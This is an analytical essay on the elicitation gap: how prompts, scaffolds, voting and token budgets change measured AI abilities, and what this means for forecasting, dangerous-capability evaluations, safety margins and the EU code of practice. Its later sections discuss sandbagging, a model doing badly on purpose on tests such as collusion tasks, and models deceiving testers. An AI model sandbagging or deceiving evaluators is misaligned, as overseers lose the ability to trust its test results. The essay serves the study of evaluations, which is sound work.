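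The best controlled test comes from Gundlach and colleagues, though it concerns changes to pretraining, not elicitation. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of them achieved only a 7.9-fold gain.

The gains from elicitation techniques also overlap. On GSM8K, PaLM 540B scored 13.9 points higher with worked examples than with "Let's think step by step". With majority voting added to both, the difference fell to 4.3 points. Part of the drop occurs because scores can't exceed 100%. But even on an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, which allows for that limit, the worked examples would be worth less than half as many tenfold increases in compute with voting as without. Voting evidently corrected many of the errors that the worked examples would have prevented.

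The order also matters. DeepMind added six techniques, one after another, to a model with about a billion parameters in AlphaCode, its system for programming contests. The model's solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. Together, the six techniques were equivalent to a little over 6 times the training compute, because a model with 300 million parameters and all six techniques beat the larger model without them.

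Some pairs of techniques produce a larger gain together than multiplying their separate gains would predict. For example, generating a hundred candidate solutions is useful only with a way to choose among them, and a verifier can do that only when there is more than one candidate. Eli and Joel, writing for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, call how techniques combine one of the most important unknowns and recommend experiments to study it.

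### From one task to another

A factor measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the factor on another. One example is Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gains from fitted lines.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Implied factor for voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 700 |
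| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high. The largest PaLM model is 67 times the size of the smallest, so any figure above 67 is an extrapolation. The fine-tuning did have a large effect on MATH, where the smallest Minerva model beat the largest PaLM model. No single number can describe the effect of majority voting, because its figure is 700 on one mathematics benchmark and 1.2 on another.

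The gains from other techniques also vary. Toolformer gained nothing in translation, although it had a translation tool. Epoch's estimate of the gain from reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget was four times as high on a mathematics contest as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed no gain from reasoning. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on four reasoning datasets and found that no way of using inference compute was always best.

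The same is true of scaffolds. On OOLONG-Synth, an older test of reading long texts, Pham and colleagues found that all four of their scaffolds raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, in one case from 64% to 86%. On LongBench-v2, another such test, every setup scored between 60% and 68%, but the test had 50 questions, so chance could explain the differences.

Gains may not carry over between models either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that the same scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's. It also cites ten reruns of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified, whose scores differed by up to 6 points. On a curve that rises by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, 6 points correspond to a 2.5-fold increase in compute, so chance alone could produce an apparent compute-equivalent gain of that size.

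### Does the gap grow with capability?

How the gap changes with capability depends partly on the unit. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, a technique that always has the same effect as tripling training compute adds about 1.5 points to a model scoring 5%, 7 points to one scoring 50% and 1 point to one scoring 95%. The gap in points therefore grows and then shrinks as models improve, even though the gap in compute stays the same.

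Most of the evidence measures the gap in benchmark points rather than training compute, and it conflicts on whether the gap grows as models improve. In 2022, chain of thought helped only large models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models can do harder tasks when they get larger token budgets, and they expect scores under fixed budgets to understate ability more as models advance. But scaffolds have tended to help weaker models more, with exceptions.

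A plausible explanation is that some techniques only help models that already have a certain skill, while others make up for a skill the model lacks. A model that writes nonsense doesn't improve by writing more, and a model that loses track of its work can't make use of 50 million tokens. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and in the GSM8K study larger verifiers needed fewer training problems than smaller ones before they began to help. By contrast, a scaffold that splits up a long text does something a strong model may be able to do without help. The scaffold's value in training compute often can't be stated, because several weak models score 0% without it, which leaves no usable curve of scores without the scaffold to compare against.

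*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, is evidence against a simple rule for how scaffolds affect scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in its best scaffold and 69.8% in its worst, a spread of 22.5 points. The spread was 12.7 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, and at most 0.9 for GLM-5.1. These spreads measure the difference between scaffolds, not the gain from using one, but they show that a strong model can still score much lower in the wrong scaffold.

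Training also closes old gaps. Asking PaLM to reason improved its GSM8K score as much as training it with about 9 times the compute would have, while o3 Mini, which reasons unprompted, did no better on average when asked to. Whether the gap has grown therefore depends on which protocol is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe the same problem in pretraining. A recent type of transformer called a mixture of experts appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, simply because developers train it with more compute, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

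## What forecasters and safety evaluators infer from the gap

AI forecasters and people who test models for dangerous abilities both rely on scores that a better protocol may later raise. If scores have stayed flat, a forecaster may predict that an ability is years away when a new prompt would already elicit it. A low score may also lead an evaluator to approve a model that becomes dangerous months later, when someone finds a better protocol for the same weights.

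### Warning signs before a jump

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the training that kept its behaviour safe does not. Ganguli, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a large model's average loss is predictable even though its specific abilities are not. If dangerous abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably, nobody will have a chance to practise handling a weaker version first.

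A 2022 LessWrong post drew a more hopeful conclusion from seven BIG-Bench tasks. Scores on these tasks rose sharply at a certain model size, but the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) had improved smoothly. The post argued that testers might therefore see deception or power-seeking coming by tracking how likely models are to produce it. An update narrowed the claim, saying that testers can use a rising trend to predict that a behaviour will eventually appear, but not when.

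One critic asked which point on each smooth line was supposed to mark the jump. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 30%. A model that picks the likeliest answer will then get the question right if the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 20%, but not if it has 40%, even though the smooth line is the same in both cases.

The critic also objected that the post showed smooth lines only for tasks with a jump. If tasks that never improve have equally smooth lines, a smooth line doesn't help predict a jump. Sudden changes inside a model can also barely show in its loss. Anthropic had found one such change in language models, which learn fairly abruptly during training to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

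The most important objection here is that a flat curve may reflect only how testers prompted the model. On Web of Lies, prompting models to write out their steps turned a flat curve into a steep one with no further training, and the critic saw no reason to think that this was the best possible prompt. Log-likelihood has the same problem, because a model will also assign a low probability to a behaviour that the prompt fails to elicit.

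A defender of the post agreed that likelihood alone isn't enough to predict a jump, and that one would also need to know what counts as success, how long the answers are and how much the model's outputs vary. The defender proposed an experiment in which someone who hasn't seen the large models' results predicts them from the small models' results, and expected the predictions to succeed. If the critic is right, the predictions should often fail, and a new prompt could overturn even the successful ones.

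Snell and colleagues later ran something close to this experiment and, by fine-tuning small models, predicted the onset well on four benchmarks. This supports the defender's claim that prediction is possible, but also the critic's claim that a smooth line isn't enough, since the method needed training data for each task and could predict the onset only about a factor of four in compute ahead. Sorting a benchmark's questions by difficulty can also help, because below the threshold, opposite trends on easy and hard questions may cancel out and leave the average flat.

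*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reaches the pessimistic conclusion in its title. Early studies that tried to predict benchmark scores directly from model size, data or compute often found a noisy relationship, but many studies found a more consistent one when they used pretraining loss instead.

None of these methods can predict a new protocol. Whether the rise on Web of Lies counts as sudden progress depends on what one is forecasting. Finding the prompt that raised the score did not improve the largest PaLM model itself, but it changed what people could do with the model. For anyone worried about misuse, the date of that discovery matters more than the date of training.

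### The argument about an overhang

In March 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do or of how people might misuse it.

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made a broader version of this claim on LessWrong in 2025. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it, as prompts and scaffolds improved. Companies put their effort into building the next model instead of studying the current one, so current models probably have many abilities nobody has found. Alfour worried about safety plans with red lines, levels of ability at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. By the time a test shows a model has reached the line, its untapped abilities may already be well past it.

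The respondent who gave the most detailed reply accepted that an overhang may exist but guessed that it had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, which should bring out most of what a model can easily do on similar tasks, at least with the inference budget used in training. The respondent made exceptions for messy real-world tasks whose results are hard to check, and for very large inference budgets, which might show today what cheaper models will do in 6 to 12 months.

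For the messy tasks, the reply suggested assuming, as a rough bound, that a model could do them as well as the tasks it trained on. This bound is conservative if the messy tasks are harder for the model, as they usually seem to be. It would fail for any task that models are unexpectedly good at, and the reply listed little-known superhuman skills as another possible source of overhang.

Others in the discussion disagreed about how to interpret failures outside programming. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and attributed many of its mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as better prompts and business tools. One participant expected far more work on elicitation to remove a large part of such errors. Another thought models might be worse at operating a computer than at writing code. The shop's results fit both explanations, and only a rerun with better tools could distinguish between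 them.

A sceptic asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with maximum elicitation. Answering this requires testing the old model under the new protocol, the cell usually missing from the two-by-two test. The sceptic also wanted an example of something useful that current models could do but nobody was getting them to do. Alfour answered that failing to think of one is weak evidence, because people know much more about using models now than they did three years earlier and will know more in another three. He is right that nobody can list undiscovered techniques, but his answer also makes the claim hard to refute, since any failed search might have missed the right technique.

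Evidence on prompts supports the reply. Asking o3 Mini to reason added nothing on average, because it had already learned to do so in training. The part of the gap due to token budgets, however, seems to have grown, since AISI found that larger budgets rarely changed results on its cyber tasks until about November 2025. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon by about 2.8 doublings. At the rate of progress The Decoder gives for the smaller budget, models would need about six to eight months to improve that much, so the reply's guess of 6 to 12 months looks about right, at least for cyber tasks.

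The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence for an overhang than it seems, because Alfour's claim is about abilities nobody has yet brought out, but OpenAI already knew what the model could do when it kept its reasoning.

### What the Epoch index can settle

Both sides make claims about models in general, so an average over many benchmarks might test those claims better than any single benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The highest score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the newer pace at about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before April 2024. Using data to September 2026, it estimated 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth has been fairly steady since it sped up.

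In simplified form, the index fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

$$\text{score}_{m,b}\approx\sigma\big(k_b\,(a_m-d_b)\big).$$

Here $a_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $d_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $k_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with ability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose better prompts and scaffolds help a model as much as $g_m$ extra points of ability would. Its scores depend on $a_m+g_m$, so the fit can estimate only the sum. A model with an ability of 140 and no help from its protocol gets the same index value as one with an ability of 130 and 10 points of help. Testers have to run the same model under more than one protocol to separate the two terms, because adding more benchmarks doesn't do so.

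The index also can't directly show whether the elicitation gap is growing. It measures what models did under the protocols in use, which is their best possible performance minus the gap. A growing gap would therefore make progress in best possible performance look slower than it was, and a shrinking one would make it look faster.

Better elicitation probably explains some of the faster growth in scores, but the steady growth since 2024 makes it unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose the best possible performance kept rising at 8 points a year, and the other 7 points came from closing the gap. Between April 2024 and September 2026, the gap would have shrunk by about 17 points. Since it can't fall below zero, it would have had to start at 17 points or more, which is about the distance from GPT-4 to o1 in Epoch AI's figures. Elicitation has produced gains that dramatic on single benchmarks,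 such as PaLM's on GSM8K, but a gap that large across the whole index would be surprising.

### Why a low score doesn't show safety

Gwern's maxim also applies to dangerous-capability tests, so a model's failure on one is weaker evidence than a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that security measures must at least protect against the abilities a test has demonstrated. The test gives only a lower bound, so the measures have to go further, and nobody can be certain how much further.

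A second reason for caution is that evaluators test models on proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful activity. These proxies may be too narrow, and people outside the test may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. This problem would remain even if evaluators elicited a model's best possible performance on the proxies.

In 2024, METR had about ten days to test early versions of o1, and said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities. The models reasoned and planned well, small changes to the scaffold raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. An evaluator who sees such quick gains has good reason to expect more. But a score that stays flat through weeks of serious effort to raise it is some evidence that the model is near its limit.

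If evaluators need weeks to learn how to test a new model properly, a short period of access before release may end while the model's scores are still rising. One commenter on METR's result noted that people were already discussing regulation to require a long enough testing period.

### Bounding the attacker instead of the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to derive an upper bound from elicitation. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure of risk, builds a proxy task, gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and extrapolates to the real risk.

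The bound comes from comparing people. A red team is a group that attacks a system in order to test it. Let $F_r$ be the highest score the red team gets out of the model and $F_a$ the highest that real attackers will get. If the red team is at least as capable as the attackers, the developer can argue that

$$F_a\le F_r.$$

This requires the red team only to do at least as well as the attackers, not to find the best possible protocol. In the essay's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is larger than the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably more skilled.

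This inequality is an empirical claim and can be false, unlike the lower bound in a capability test. A less skilled attacker may have more time or get lucky.

The comparison also goes out of date. No red team can match the whole machine learning field, which keeps publishing better methods that attackers can use. The essay therefore recommends rerunning the tests as scaffolds and post-training improve. Repeated testing protects people only if the developer can respond to a bad result. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

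A further difficulty is that the model itself might underperform by refusing harmful tasks, imitating the way a human would answer, or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Fine-tuning can remove such behaviour only if the model shows it on the training tasks as well as in the test, and training penalises it.

Either condition can fail. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten tasks into five for training and five for testing, and one test task is to collude with another model. If the model sandbags only on collusion, training won't correct it. The training signal can also be too weak, because human demonstrations may not show a model its best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to copy the experts might therefore do worse than one that works in its own way.

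The experiments with password-locked models give some reassurance, since a few demonstrations usually restored the hidden ability. But those models underperformed whenever the password was missing, so the behaviour showed up on the training tasks. The ability would be harder to restore in a model that sandbagged only on a few important tasks.

An unexpected dip in a scaling curve could be a sign of sandbagging. But according to the essay, many abilities scale unpredictably anyway, which limits what a dip can prove. A dip can also occur when a prompt suits one generation of models but not the next, so evaluators would have to rule out the protocol as the cause before suspecting sandbagging.

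### How large should a safety margin be?

Since some under-elicitation will remain, evaluators can allow for it with a safety margin, an amount by which they assume a model could exceed its measured score. If $S$ is the score, $M$ the margin and $T$ the level that calls for stronger safeguards, the developer adds the safeguards once

$$S+M\ge T.$$

The hard part is choosing $M$. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant distinguished a strict guarantee from a probabilistic forecast. A strict guarantee would prove that a model will never behave in a certain way, even with future elicitation techniques, and the participant thought this was out of reach. A probabilistic forecast gives a range for what the model may turn out to be able to do, and the developer treats the model differently if the 95% upper bound crosses the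 threshold.

An evaluator can get such a bound from past gains. Suppose there are records of how much the scores of 19 earlier models rose in the year after their first test. If the new model is no different in kind, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the new model has a 1 in 20 chance of gaining more than any earlier one. The largest past gain then serves as a 95% margin. If that gain was 18 points, a model that scores 35 against a threshold of 50 needs the stronger safeguards, because it could plausibly reach 53.

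With $n$ earlier models, the chance that a new model's gain is larger than any of theirs is $1/(n+1)$. With four earlier models, there is a 20% chance that the margin is too small, and many dangerous-capability tests are too new to have results from even four comparable earlier models.

The main objection is that the new model may differ in kind from earlier ones, and more records wouldn't remove it. Gains recorded before late 2024 would have missed those from training models to reason at length. Records from before November 2025 would have understated what AISI's agents could gain from 50 million tokens. The past gains are also lower bounds, because nobody knows the best protocol for the old models either. Converting the gains into training compute doesn't help much, since the compute estimates vary enormously between benchmarks.

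It is better for an evaluator to test more often than to choose a very wide margin. If the margin is so wide that every new model crosses the threshold, the test no longer affects the decision. A margin that has to last three months can be smaller than one that has to last three years, because fewer new techniques will appear in that time. For a model with public weights, the margin has to cover everything people will ever learn to do with it. Detailed scaling laws would also help, but relying on them is risky because such laws have a poor record on benchmark scores.

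### Elicitation in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Under that chapter, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for these risks. They have to minimise the chance of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. Suggested methods include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changing the inference budget, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, the elicitation effort has to match what relevant attackers could realistically manage, and the test conditions have to match how the developer expects people to use the model. A fixed-protocol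 score from a public leaderboard would rarely meet either standard.

The code also requires signatories to include safety margins in their criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margins must allow for under-elicitation in the tests, improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, and safeguard failures. The code doesn't specify how large the margins should be, so each developer has to estimate how much its own tests understate a model's abilities.
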